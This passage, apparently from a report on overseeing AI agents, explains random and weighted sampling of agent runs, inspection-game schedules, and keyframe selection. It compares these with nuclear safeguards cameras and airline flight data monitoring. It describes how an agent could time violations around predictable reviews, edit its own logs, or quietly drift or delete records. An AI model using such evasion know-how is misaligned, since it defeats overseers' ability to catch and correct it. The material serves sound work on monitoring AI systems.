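Sampling is far better at measuring things that happen fairly often. In the earlier example, a reviewer finds reward hacking in 21 of 1,000 random runs. The 95% confidence interval for the share they would find by reading every run is about 1.3% to 3.2%. That interval is almost the same whether the 1,000 runs came from 20,000 or 20 million, so a company can measure a rate in a huge deployment by reading about as many runs as it would for a small one. If it takes a new sample every month, it will usually notice when the rate doubles.

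### Reading risky actions more often

A reviewer who samples purely at random will spend most of their time on harmless, routine actions. Suppose a week's runs contain 100,000 tool calls, of which 1,000 delete files, use passwords or send data outside the company. If the reviewer has time for 600 calls, a random sample would include about six of these risky ones. The reviewer could instead read 300 of the 1,000 risky calls and 300 of the 99,000 routine ones.

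Say the reviewer finds 12 bad calls among the risky ones and one among the routine ones. That is 13 out of 600, or 2.2%, which is far too high an estimate for the whole week because the reviewer deliberately oversampled the risky calls. To correct for this, they weight each call they read by the number of calls it represents. Each risky call represents 1,000/300, or about 3.3 calls, and each routine one represents 330. The estimate is 12 × 3.3 + 1 × 330, or about 370 bad calls, which is 0.37% of the total.

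In general, if item $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of selection, the estimated number of bad items is

$$\hat{B} = \sum_{i\ \text{found bad}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

A bad item adds $1/\pi_i$ to the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds one. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over repeated samples.

An estimate from a single sample can still be far from the true count. In the example, 330 of the estimated 370 bad calls come from one routine call, and the estimate would have been 40 if the reviewer had not drawn it. The reviewer knows fairly well how many risky calls were bad but very little about the routine ones. They would know even less if they had skipped the routine calls, because weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being selected. Reviewers can also use a monitor's suspicion scores to set the selection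 probabilities, as long as runs with low scores still have some chance of being read.

### Snapshots at fixed intervals

Instead of sampling from a list, an auditor can look at regular times, say at a screenshot every 30 seconds. If the interval is $T$ and an event lasts for a time $d$, the chance that at least one snapshot shows it is

$$P = \begin{cases} d/T & \text{if } d < T \\ 1 & \text{if } d \ge T \end{cases}$$

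When an auditor takes snapshots at a fixed interval $T$, an event that lasts longer than $T$ always appears in at least one of them. A shorter event of length $d$ that starts at a random time appears with probability $d/T$, so an event a tenth as long as the interval appears a tenth of the time.

Some agents use a computer by looking at pictures of the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. An auditor who has a screenshot from every 30 seconds of the run will certainly see a form that the agent spent two minutes filling in, but has only a 10% chance of seeing a warning that it dismissed after three seconds. The screenshots show quite accurately how the agent spent its time. If 40 out of 200 show an email program, the agent probably spent about a fifth of the run on email. But many of the most important acts, such as pressing "send" or "delete", take only a moment, so the screenshots can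 easily miss them.

Catching every three-second event would take a screenshot every three seconds, or 12,000 in a ten-hour run instead of 1,200. Saving one before and after each click is more efficient. But a command that runs in the background may never appear on the screen, and only the log of tool calls would show it.

An act may also leave traces that last much longer than the act. Deleting a folder takes a fraction of a second, but the folder is still missing an hour later. An auditor who compares the state of the files every ten minutes will notice unless somebody puts the folder back before the next comparison.

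### When the other side knows the schedule

The $d/T$ formula holds only if the timing of the event is independent of the timing of the snapshots. Someone who knows that a camera takes a picture exactly every ten minutes can do a nine-minute job between pictures without being photographed. A random schedule prevents this, and game theorists have worked out how to randomise it.

The problem comes from arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items from an assembly line, or a fixed number of earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The inspected country may have tampered with the items or events to make a violation harder to detect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general form of this problem, but a small case is enough to show the idea.

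Suppose an agent works for two nights and a reviewer can watch only one. The agent is trying to break a rule once, and learns after the first night whether the reviewer was watching. The reviewer scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none.

| | Agent breaks the rule on the first night | Agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer watches the first night | +1 | −1 |
| Reviewer saves the check for the second night | −1 | 0 |

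Suppose the agent waits on the first night. If the reviewer has used up the check by then, the agent can commit a violation unobserved on the second night. If the reviewer did not watch the first night, the agent can infer that the reviewer will watch the second, so it behaves.

If the reviewer's choice is fixed and the agent knows it, the agent can always force a score of −1. So the reviewer chooses at random, watching the first night with probability $p$. If the agent strikes that night, the reviewer's average score is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. If the agent waits, it is $-p$. The reviewer does best where the two are equal, at $p = 1/3$, and then averages −1/3 whatever the agent does. Tossing a coin between the two nights would be worse, since the agent would wait and the reviewer would average −1/2. The second night deserves more weight because an agent that sees a check on the first night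 knows it won't be watched on the second.

With one check and more than two nights, the reviewer is twice as likely to check the last night as any other. The reviewer's average result soon becomes poor as nights are added, and is −0.82 with ten. The extra weight on the last night depends on the penalty. If a caught violator is stopped but loses nothing more, von Stengel shows that the best plan is an ordinary random sample, with every set of nights equally likely. The same should hold when a reviewer reads a transcript afterwards, since the agent cannot see which parts the reviewer has read. Reading 50 of 554 tool calls at random then gives a 9% chance of catching a single bad call, wherever the agent placed it.

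Auditors rarely know how many violations they have missed, but in this game they don't need to, because the inspector's best schedule is the same however many have already succeeded. It also stays the same if some violations are worth more than others, provided that the penalties rise in proportion. For example, the last in a series of thefts might be worth more because it yields enough material for a bomb.

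Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculates that ticket inspectors should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they would check one passenger in twenty, and paying and dodging would cost the same on average. In theory, the fines should just cover the cost of the checks. But in Munich, where the rate of checks was close to the calculated one, the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that the checks were not truly random and habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. Agents might likewise detect a pattern in the reviews, for example if people only read runs from office hours. Reviewers should use a random number generator to choose runs, because people who try to choose at random tend to fall into patterns.

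The inspector can make the odds of an inspection public. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. In one version of the game, both sides lose if a violation is discovered. The inspector uses something like a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect in each period, and everyone can verify the odds. The inspected side then does best to obey the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

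A low chance of detection can be enough to deter someone who has a lot to lose. If a violator gains $G$ when undetected and loses $L$ when caught, a violation stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection exceeds $G/(G+L)$. A 9% chance is enough if the loss is a little more than ten times the gain. It is much less clear that this works on AI agents. An operator can shut down or retrain a model that misbehaves, but the model may not treat this as a loss, and an agent that breaks a rule by mistake has not weighed the chance of being caught.

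### How nuclear inspectors review their cameras

Nuclear safeguards are checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out worldwide, and Euratom inspectors do so in the European Union. Inspectors rely on cameras between visits. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras in storage areas, around spent fuel ponds and wherever else material could pass.

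The cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than film and are easier to analyse. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on what inspectors need to verify. Cameras take pictures more often in an enrichment plant than in a storage area, where moving anything heavy may require a crane, so a diversion would take long enough to show up even at a long interval. The IAEA estimates the shortest $d$ that a violation could have and sets $T$ accordingly, so a fixed interval is safe even if the other side knows it. The agency also encrypts the pictures and puts the cameras in housings that reveal tampering, which deals with part of Dresher's worry. Agents' logs need similar protection, since an agent that can edit its own transcript can defeat any sample. Sampling can also help test whether a set of records is complete, as investigators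 did after the Hugging Face incident.

A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces about 26,000 in half a year, and one that takes a picture every second produces almost 16 million. Very few show anything relevant, so for years inspectors have used software that compares successive pictures and flags those in which something changed within a marked area, such as the edge of a pond. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* (2015) explains that this works well for regular processes, but whoever marks the areas has to know the process. The method also works badly in busy places. PNNL, a US government laboratory, looked at parts of enrichment plants where staff are present around the clock and cameras triggered by time or motion produce too many pictures. It recommended triggering the cameras by radiation instead, so that they would respond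 to a cylinder of uranium but not to a passing worker.

Motion is a poor guide to what inspectors care about, so researchers began to train software to recognise the relevant objects. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* describes a neural network that researchers from the IAEA and two US laboratories trained to find spent-fuel casks. It reached a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 pictures. This score reflects both how many casks the network found and how many false alarms it raised, so it is not the share of casks found. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later IAEA system was far more accurate than motion detection at finding cask movements. The system flags these movements for inspectors, who still interpret them.

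A detector trained in one plant may be useless in the next, where the objects and activities look different. Inspectors also can't send secret pictures to an outside company for labelling, as *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023) points out. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore built a tool that lets inspectors train a small model for each camera and each area of interest. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool combines a general vision model with a simple classifier that sorts pictures into relevant and irrelevant. To reduce the labelling work, the tool uses active learning, which selects the pictures whose labels would help most, and label propagation, which extends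 an inspector's label to similar pictures.

*How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (Joint Research Centre, May 2026) reports that the tool can cut the events needing manual review by 98%, from 700 in six months to 11, while "still spotting everything that matters". "Everything" is a very strong claim, and the article gives no detection rate to support it. It mentions only a lengthy process of testing and validation with the inspectors, and Casado-Coscolla and colleagues likewise refer to a validation campaign at the inspectorates. It is reassuring that the inspectors took part in the tests, since they would have to answer for a missed diversion, but they also work for the organisations that developed the tool.

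This would be hard to prove. Suppose inspectors tested the tool on old pictures containing 11 relevant events they already knew about, and it found all 11. The true miss rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the tool would have to find about 300 known events without missing any. Inspectors could also check the 689 events that the tool discarded. If exactly one of them was relevant, a random sample of 300 would include it only 44% of the time, so it would be better to check all 689, at least during the trial. Even then, inspectors would not find anything that was missing from the original 700.

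Another difficulty is that nearly all relevant events in ordinary footage are activities the plant has declared, and someone diverting material would try to disguise it. *Detecting Anomalies in Safeguards Surveillance Data* (Gastelum, Smith and Hamel, 2019) suggests software that learns what normally happens in front of a camera, predicts the next image and flags large differences from what the camera records. The software doesn't need examples of violations. The researchers, at Sandia National Laboratories, planned to test it on staged scenarios, including a loop of old footage. But unusual events are often not suspicious. For example, the anomaly score rose in one sequence when a strobe light flashed.

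### Checking a monitor with a random sample

Randomly sampling what a filter has discarded is one of the few ways to learn about its mistakes without knowing in advance what they look like. OpenAI, for instance, randomly checks agent activity that its monitoring has not flagged. How much these checks reveal depends on how common the missed cases are.

In the earlier example, a monitor checks 10,000 runs, ten of them bad, and flags nine of the bad runs along with 200 harmless ones. That leaves 9,791 unflagged runs, one of which is bad. A reviewer who reads 300 of them at random has about a 3% chance of finding it. The reviewer will most likely find nothing and conclude, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs are bad, which could still be as many as 97 runs. As far as the reviewer can tell, the monitor might have caught nine bad runs out of nine or nine out of 106, so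 its detection rate could be anything from about 8% to 100%.

To test the monitor on rare cases, an auditor has to plant some. If the monitor flags all 300 planted bad runs, it probably misses fewer than 1% of runs like those, though real misconduct may look different. The random sample is more useful for common problems that nobody thought to plant. If the monitor misses a form of reward hacking that occurs in 2% of unflagged runs, a random sample of 300 unflagged runs will almost certainly include at least one example, and six on average. A reviewer who recognises it can then set the monitor to check all the other runs for it.

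## Can a few selected moments represent a whole run?

Most tool calls in a random sample are routine, so a reviewer with little time may prefer to see only the moments that matter most. A keyframe is a single moment shown in place of the whole run. It is hard to know which moments matter before anyone has read the run. Much of the research on this problem uses agents that play simple video games, because many of these agents assign a number to each action they could take.

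### Scoring a moment by what is at stake

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. Many of them learn an action value, written $Q$. This is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on as usual:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

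Here $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards at the following steps, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used these values to choose clips for people to watch. They defined the importance of a situation as the gap between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the three possible actions have values of 10, 9 and 8, the importance is 2, and the agent's choice hardly matters. If the values are 10, 2 and −40, the importance is 50, because one of the actions would be disastrous. *I Don’t Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its highway exit, where staying on the highway means a long detour.

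Other researchers measure the gap differently. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average value from the best one and call a situation critical if the result exceeds a threshold. For their Pacman agents, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, subtract the second-best value. The choice can change which moments a viewer sees:

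| Values of the three actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 2, −40 | 50 | 19.3 | 8 |
| 10, 10, −40 | 50 | 16.7 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent has two equally good actions and one disastrous one. Subtracting the second-best value from the best gives zero, so the viewer would never see this moment. Subtracting the worst value has the opposite problem when there are many possible actions. An agent with a command line can delete its own work at any time, so nearly every moment would look important. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense in such settings, because an agent would never consider the worst action.

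The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent through simulated games (50 in the experiments) and scores every step. It keeps a short list of the highest-scoring moments. Once the list is full, a new moment replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. The summary shows five moments, each in a 40-step clip that includes the ten steps after it, because a single step means little without context.

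To stop clips from overlapping, the algorithm ignores the 50 steps after each moment it adds, even if one of them is more important. This does little harm in Pacman, where similar situations soon come up again, but in a single long run a skipped moment may never recur. An auditor who has the complete record can avoid the problem by scoring every step before choosing any.

The five highest-scoring moments may all be nearly the same. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new moment with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important. This lets a less important but different moment stay on the list. The method needs a measure of how similar two moments are, which is easy to define for positions in a maze and much harder for pages of an agent's transcript.

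### What viewers learned from highlights

Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, so they knew which was best. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, chose the one they would like to play on their behalf, and earned a small bonus for each correct choice. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips misled people about the best agent, apparently because that agent took more risks early on. The odds were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, but the advantage was clear for only one of the three pairs of agents.

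In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly were about 3 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and about 5 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, tripling the odds would raise this to about 82%. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was clearly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the two agents that were hardest to tell apart. Many participants explained their choice by mentioning a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent.

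These viewers chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. A reviewer who sees only keyframes doesn't know what was left out either.

Huang and colleagues tested how people react to omissions. They showed 72 people sets of example situations for an agent that plays the table-tennis game Pong, with at most one flaw in each set. Participants trusted the agent much less if it did the wrong thing in one of the examples. If an important situation was missing, their ratings did not drop significantly, although there were weak signs that they would take control from the agent more often.

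In a second study, 60 people judged two self-driving programs in a simulator. The worse program crashed only slightly more often but failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants who had seen ten critical situations per program were more willing to take control from the worse program than from the better one, while those who had watched a one-minute drive or randomly chosen situations did not reliably make this distinction. The result is mixed for auditors, because seeing the critical situations also raised trust in both programs and made people less inclined to take control from either, including the worse one.

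### Choosing moments for other reasons

A moment can be worth showing for reasons other than high stakes. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) also selected situations that an agent met very often or very rarely, and those in which its choices were most or least predictable. They looked for low points, where no situation the agent could reach next was worse, and high points, where none was better. Other clips followed the agent from a low point to a high point.

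Researchers tested eleven kinds of summary on three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river by jumping onto logs. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious. A third received such a large penalty during training for falling into the river that it never tried to cross. The analysis covered 77 people, who judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was overall.

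No kind of summary worked for every agent and every question. Viewers who saw only low points underrated the best agent, and showing only high points was also misleading. Summaries that mixed frequent and rare situations worked well overall. Summaries with one moment of each of six kinds did poorly, perhaps because the variety confused people.

None of the summaries made clear what was wrong with the agent that avoided the river. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main problem was that it wouldn't jump onto a log. A clip can show only what an agent did, so keyframes from a coding agent's run won't reveal that it skipped a test it should have run, unless the software also has a list of expected steps.

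Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, chose moments from which a viewer could best predict the agent's actions in all the other situations. This requires a guess about how viewers think. They may copy the action from the most similar example, or work out the agent's goal and reason from that. Lage and colleagues built summaries for both ways of thinking and asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions.

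In a simulated HIV treatment task, most people predicted the agent's actions by looking for similar examples in a summary. They were right 45% of the time with summaries designed for this approach and 33% with the other kind, compared with 25% for guessing. In a task about moving around a coloured grid, the type of summary made almost no difference (38% and 37% correct). Even with the better summaries, people predicted fewer than half of the agent's actions correctly. Judging summaries by prediction accuracy also seems poorly suited to catching a rare bad act, because one exception among thousands of steps barely changes the average.

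Showing more about each moment can also help. Septon and colleagues asked people to work out the priorities of agents that played Pacman or drove on a highway. Some participants saw important moments, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and others saw frequent ones. Some in each group also saw bars that split the expected reward into parts, such as the rewards for speed and for changing lanes. The bars helped more than the choice of moments did. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman, and adding it to the bars was most useful when agents had similar priorities.

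Most of these studies measured whether people understood how an agent generally behaves, while an auditor often has to find out whether something went wrong in one particular run. Five well-chosen clips may be enough to show that one Pacman player is better than another, but they are much weaker evidence that nothing bad happened in the parts they leave out.

### Written summaries instead of clips

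Since language models became good at summarising, researchers have tried replacing the clips with text. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes of each agent's behaviour, translated every observation and action into words and had GPT-4 Turbo describe the agent's strategy. They compared these descriptions with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study with 192 people. The agents moved around a small grid, looking for a key to unlock a door. One headed for its goal efficiently, one could see only the squares close to it, and one acted at random.

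Most participants (75.5%) said the text summary better explained the agent's behaviour. But when they had to match a summary to one of three videos of different agents, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy for any agent. Readers of the text were still significantly more confident in their answers for the short-sighted agent. So the preference for text is not evidence that it helps reviewers find more mistakes.

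Six specialists in reinforcement learning also checked the text. It covered about 81% of the points in their own descriptions, and they confirmed about 82% of its points, with partial matches counted as half in both figures. According to one summary, the agent frequently checked for walls. None of the experts who reviewed that summary could confirm this, whereas even an unrepresentative clip shows something the agent did.

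When several agents work together, summarizing each one separately may hide how they coordinate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that 20 people answered questions about teams of agents better with a summary that showed the cooperation directly than with a separate graph for each agent. The same probably applies to an agent that hands work to sub-agents, though the study was small.

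### What the agent's own estimates hide

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimates of what is at stake, so an agent's mistake about the stakes can keep a moment out of the summary. Suppose an agent can keep, rename or delete a folder, and it values these actions at 10, 9 and 9 because it has wrongly learned that a backup exists. The moment's importance is the highest value minus the lowest, which is only 1, so the summary leaves it out. If the true value of deleting the folder is −40, the importance should have been 50. Amir and Amir recognise this problem and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

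An auditor could instead select moments by how much worse the chosen action was than the best one. If the agent always takes the action it values most, this difference is zero by its own estimates, so finding its mistakes requires a second opinion. *I Don't Think So* compares agents by their disagreements, and an auditor could similarly look at moments where another model would have acted differently, though two models with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

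Highlights also favour dramatic moments over slow drift. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions that each lose the user one point, and none has an importance above 2. Together they lose 100 points, but the summary shows an emergency with an importance of 50 instead, even if the agent handled it perfectly. A research agent that removes a few inconvenient records at each step could change a study's conclusion without any step standing out enough to be highlighted.

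Scoring whole runs instead of moments does not remove the difficulty. In *Know your Trajectory*, F, Jay and colleagues (2025) ranked runs of a simulated moon lander by their average gap between best and worst action. The top five runs all lasted until the limit of 1,000 steps, with an average reward of 117. When they multiplied the gap by a measure of closeness to the goal, the top five were successful landings with an average reward of 207. This second ranking helps show an agent at its best, but auditors usually want to see the failures.

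### Keyframes for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model doesn't normally have a table of $Q$ values, and the number of things it could type next is practically unlimited. An auditor could estimate the values by restarting the run many times from the same point with different actions, but this would take a lot of time and compute for a task that lasts hours. It would also require a trustworthy score for the outcome, because reward hacking would get a high value if the agent could exploit the scoring program.

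Another option is to have a language model judge which steps matter. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a model labels each step of a customer-service agent's work by whether it matters for success and whether it was a mistake. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) labels a search agent's step critical if it is on the direct path to the correct answer, which excludes failed attempts and detours. Both use the labels for training, and neither definition is enough for an audit, because an agent can send customer data to the wrong address on a detour and still complete its task.

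In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closer to what an auditor needs. They collected 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something a coding agent did. They cut off each transcript before the objection and asked eight language models to identify the decision the user should check and cite the supporting passages. Given the plain transcript, the models cited at least one of the right passages in 34 to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. When software first grouped the transcript into requests, actions and responses, all eight models improved, to between 37 and 61%.

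These figures may be somewhat too low, because a model got no credit for pointing out a different but equally real problem. But the transcripts averaged only about 54,000 tokens, less than 1/200 the length of the 13-million-token research run described earlier. For three models that Sun and colleagues examined by length, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the plain transcripts to 42% on the longest, so much longer runs would probably be harder still.

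Software can also pick keyframes by looking for events in the log that are likely to matter whatever the agent's own estimates are:

- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting files, sending messages or making payments. Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on whether a backup exists, so the software has to know more than the command itself.
- **Changes of permission**, such as using a new password or switching off an approval step. These affect everything the agent can do afterwards.
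- **First contact with an outside system.** Software can keep a list of addresses and show the moment a new one appears. This works badly for a research agent that opens hundreds of websites, and it misses data sent through a familiar one.
- **Points where context was dropped.** A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it may delete or summarise older parts of a long run. The reviewer could compare the original instructions with what remained, and see whether a ban on touching a certain database had disappeared.

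Sun and colleagues' test is most relevant to irreversible actions. One of its examples is a clean-up step that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep, but the main results combine all kinds of decisions, so they don't include a detection rate for deletions alone. The game experiments provide little evidence on the other criteria, because Pacman has no passwords to change and no outside systems to contact.

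Sun and colleagues also tried reviewing an agent's work at set points. Their software, connected to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, checked for important choices that the plan left open, changes to the plan, and conclusions without enough evidence. In five research tasks based on real problems, Codex told the user about the key issue only when the reviews were added. In one task, the issue was that a fallback procedure had changed how the experiment used random numbers. Five selected cases can show that the idea is workable, but not how often it fails.

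An auditor could measure that by planting known bad acts in a set of runs, showing the selected keyframes to some reviewers and an equal number of random moments to others, and counting how many acts each group finds. The test should also include harmless runs, because a page full of deletions and password changes may look alarming even when the agent had permission for all of them.

A reviewer can also combine the two kinds of selection. If the rules pick out 30 of the 554 tool calls in a run and the reviewer has time for 50, the reviewer can choose the other 20 at random from the rest. Those 20 would probably miss a single bad call, so catching rare acts depends almost entirely on the rules. But if the agent drifted from its instructions in 100 of the remaining calls, the random sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

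## How does flight data monitoring find the flights that need a human look?

Since the 1970s, airlines have used software to pick out the moments of a flight that people should look at. In flight data monitoring, an airline routinely collects the data its aircraft record on ordinary flights and searches them for signs of danger, so that it can act before an accident. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) explains in *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013) that monitoring has been an international standard since 2005 for commercial aircraft of more than 27 tonnes, and British and European law require it. It is voluntary for US airlines, whose programmes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004).

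### From the aircraft to the analyst

The Boeing 707 of 1958 recorded five parameters, which are measured quantities such as altitude, airspeed or engine temperature. The Boeing 787 records about 2,000, according to Li (2013), in *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*. At one value a second, 2,000 parameters produce 14.4 million numbers on a two-hour flight, slightly more than the 13 million tokens in the research run described earlier. Yet CAA reports that one person can run the whole monitoring programme for an airline with five aircraft, and that a small department can run one for scores of aircraft.

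Flight data monitoring works because a person sees hardly any of the data. An aircraft's sensors send their readings to two recorders. One sits in a crash-proof case for accident investigators. The other, the quick access recorder, often stores more and is easier to get data out of. Maintenance staff collect its memory card every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits the data wirelessly within about 15 minutes of landing. Software on the ground then converts the raw data into speeds, heights and angles, checks their quality, hides anything that could identify the crew, and looks for exceedances, such as coming in to land a little too fast.

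An exceedance is a measured value beyond a set limit, such as a bank angle of more than 45 degrees. The limits come from the aircraft's manual, the airline's own procedures and general good practice. Airlines often set more than one limit for the same parameter. In an FAA example, the airline includes every bank of 45 degrees or more in its statistics, but may contact the crew or investigate further if the angle reaches 60 degrees.

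A large deviation is not necessarily dangerous. In *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), its guidance for offshore helicopter flights, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns operators not to treat these severity levels as levels of risk. A safe outcome can also be misleading. The CAA points out that an aircraft that touches down too far along the runway may stop in time only because that runway has good grip.

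### Why a fast approach may be a false alarm

Suppose the target landing speed is 140 knots, and the software checks for speeds more than 15 knots above the target that last at least three seconds below 500 feet. At 400 feet, the recorder shows 158 knots for five seconds. That is 18 knots above the target, so the software reports an exceedance.

An analyst first checks whether the numbers are right. The target speed depends on the aircraft's weight, and CAA lists wrong weights among the errors that are hard to spot. A wing's lift grows with the square of the speed, so the right landing speed grows with the square root of the weight. If the software assumed 60 tonnes and the aircraft really weighed 66, the target should have been

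$$140 \times \sqrt{66/60} \approx 147 \text{ knots}$$

The aircraft was then only 11 knots too fast, which is within the limit.

Physics also helps analysts find faulty sensors. In a level turn at bank angle $\varphi$, the force on the aircraft, as a multiple of its weight, is

$$n = \frac{1}{\cos\varphi}$$

A 30-degree turn produces 1.15 g and a 45-degree turn 1.41 g. If the recorder shows 1.45 g in a steady 30-degree turn, one of the readings is wrong. The CAA mentions accelerometers that stick and show 1.3 g while the aircraft is standing still, which would produce exactly this discrepancy. Such a sensor could make a normal landing look like a hard one.

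Even if the recorded speed is correct, the flight may have been normal. A gust can raise the airspeed for a few seconds, and crews often add a few knots when the wind is gusty. In a similar example from the FAA, an aircraft appears far off course because it is switching to a parallel runway. The measurement is accurate, but the software is comparing the flight with the wrong path.

Faulty data can hide events as well. CAA describes a fault in which a unit on the aircraft smooths out rapid changes in acceleration, removing the peaks that mark a hard landing. If a pilot reports a hard landing and the software did not flag it, the analyst should suspect the data or the rule. Airlines can also replay old flights that contain known incidents, or alter the data from a normal flight to simulate one, and check whether the software detects the incident. These tests, like planting bad runs to test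 a monitor, cover only problems that somebody has thought of.

The FAA warns that this checking tends to take much longer than airlines expect, and that three to six months usually pass between the first recording and the official start of a programme.

### Asking the crew, and counting

If the weight was right and the air was calm, the data show that the approach was too fast, but not why. To find out, the airline goes through an intermediary whom the FAA calls the gatekeeper, usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' association. The gatekeeper can look up which crew flew the aircraft, but only for a limited time. Nobody may approach the pilots without the gatekeeper's agreement.

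The captain of the fast flight might explain that air traffic control had asked for extra speed because another aircraft was close behind. In that case, retraining the crew would achieve little, and the airline might do better to talk to the airport. In the sample agreement that CAA prints, the airline and the pilots' representatives acknowledge that too many calls would make each one less valuable, so they track how many they make.

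A single delayed action can lead an airline to change training for all its crews. The CAA describes a crew that broke off a landing and climbed away, but didn't raise the landing gear until more than 30 seconds after setting the flaps. The airline added this manoeuvre to its next simulator sessions, which showed that crews easily forgot the gear if one pilot failed to call out that the aircraft was climbing.

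After validation, the event goes into a database. The FAA considers combined data from many flights more useful than details of a single flight for finding the causes of recurring problems. But what analysts find depends on how they group the flights. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, investigators found that the airline had an unusually high rate of hard landings on runway 09. The airline had not noticed because it had calculated rates for each airport but not for each runway. It had also never decided what rate would be too high.

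In a made-up example, 1% of 900 landings on one runway are hard, as are 6% of 100 landings on the other, but the rate for the whole airport is only 1.5%. Splitting the data by runway reveals the problem, but splitting too finely leaves too few flights in each group. Even with six hard landings out of 100, the true rate could be between about 2% and 13%.

Europe is only now setting minimum standards for much of this. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) lists several weaknesses in the existing guidance, including that it sets no performance targets for collecting, processing and analysing data, and no minimum set of risks to monitor. The changes apply from December 2027. Under the new text for offshore helicopters, operators with at least 20 helicopters should have usable data from at least 80% of their flights, and smaller operators from 60%. The software should process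 80% of the collected flights within 22 days or before the helicopter has made ten more flights. Analysts should validate 80% of the most significant events within 15 days of detection.

So even where every helicopter is in the programme, up to two flights in five may be missing. It could also be 37 days before a person confirms a serious deviation, and the operator would still meet both deadlines. That may be soon enough to change a procedure, but far too late to stop the deviation.

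### What fixed limits miss

A flight can be very unusual without breaking any single limit. Flights can also break a limit by chance. Suppose the software measures six things about each landing, such as speed, height and rate of descent, and flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 99.7% of values fall within that range. If the six measurements are independent, about one flight in 60 will still break at least one limit.

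Now take a flight that is two standard deviations from the average on all six. It breaks no limit. But we can measure how far the whole flight is from average by adding up the squares of the six deviations:

$$D^2 = 6 \times 2^2 = 24$$

Only about one flight in 1,900 would score that high by chance, so the software would flag many flights that are fairly ordinary overall and miss a far stranger one. The exact figures would differ in practice because real measurements are not independent. For example, an aircraft that is too high often comes down faster. But a landing that is slightly fast, slightly high and slightly late with the flaps may well deserve more attention than one that is clearly too fast and otherwise perfect.

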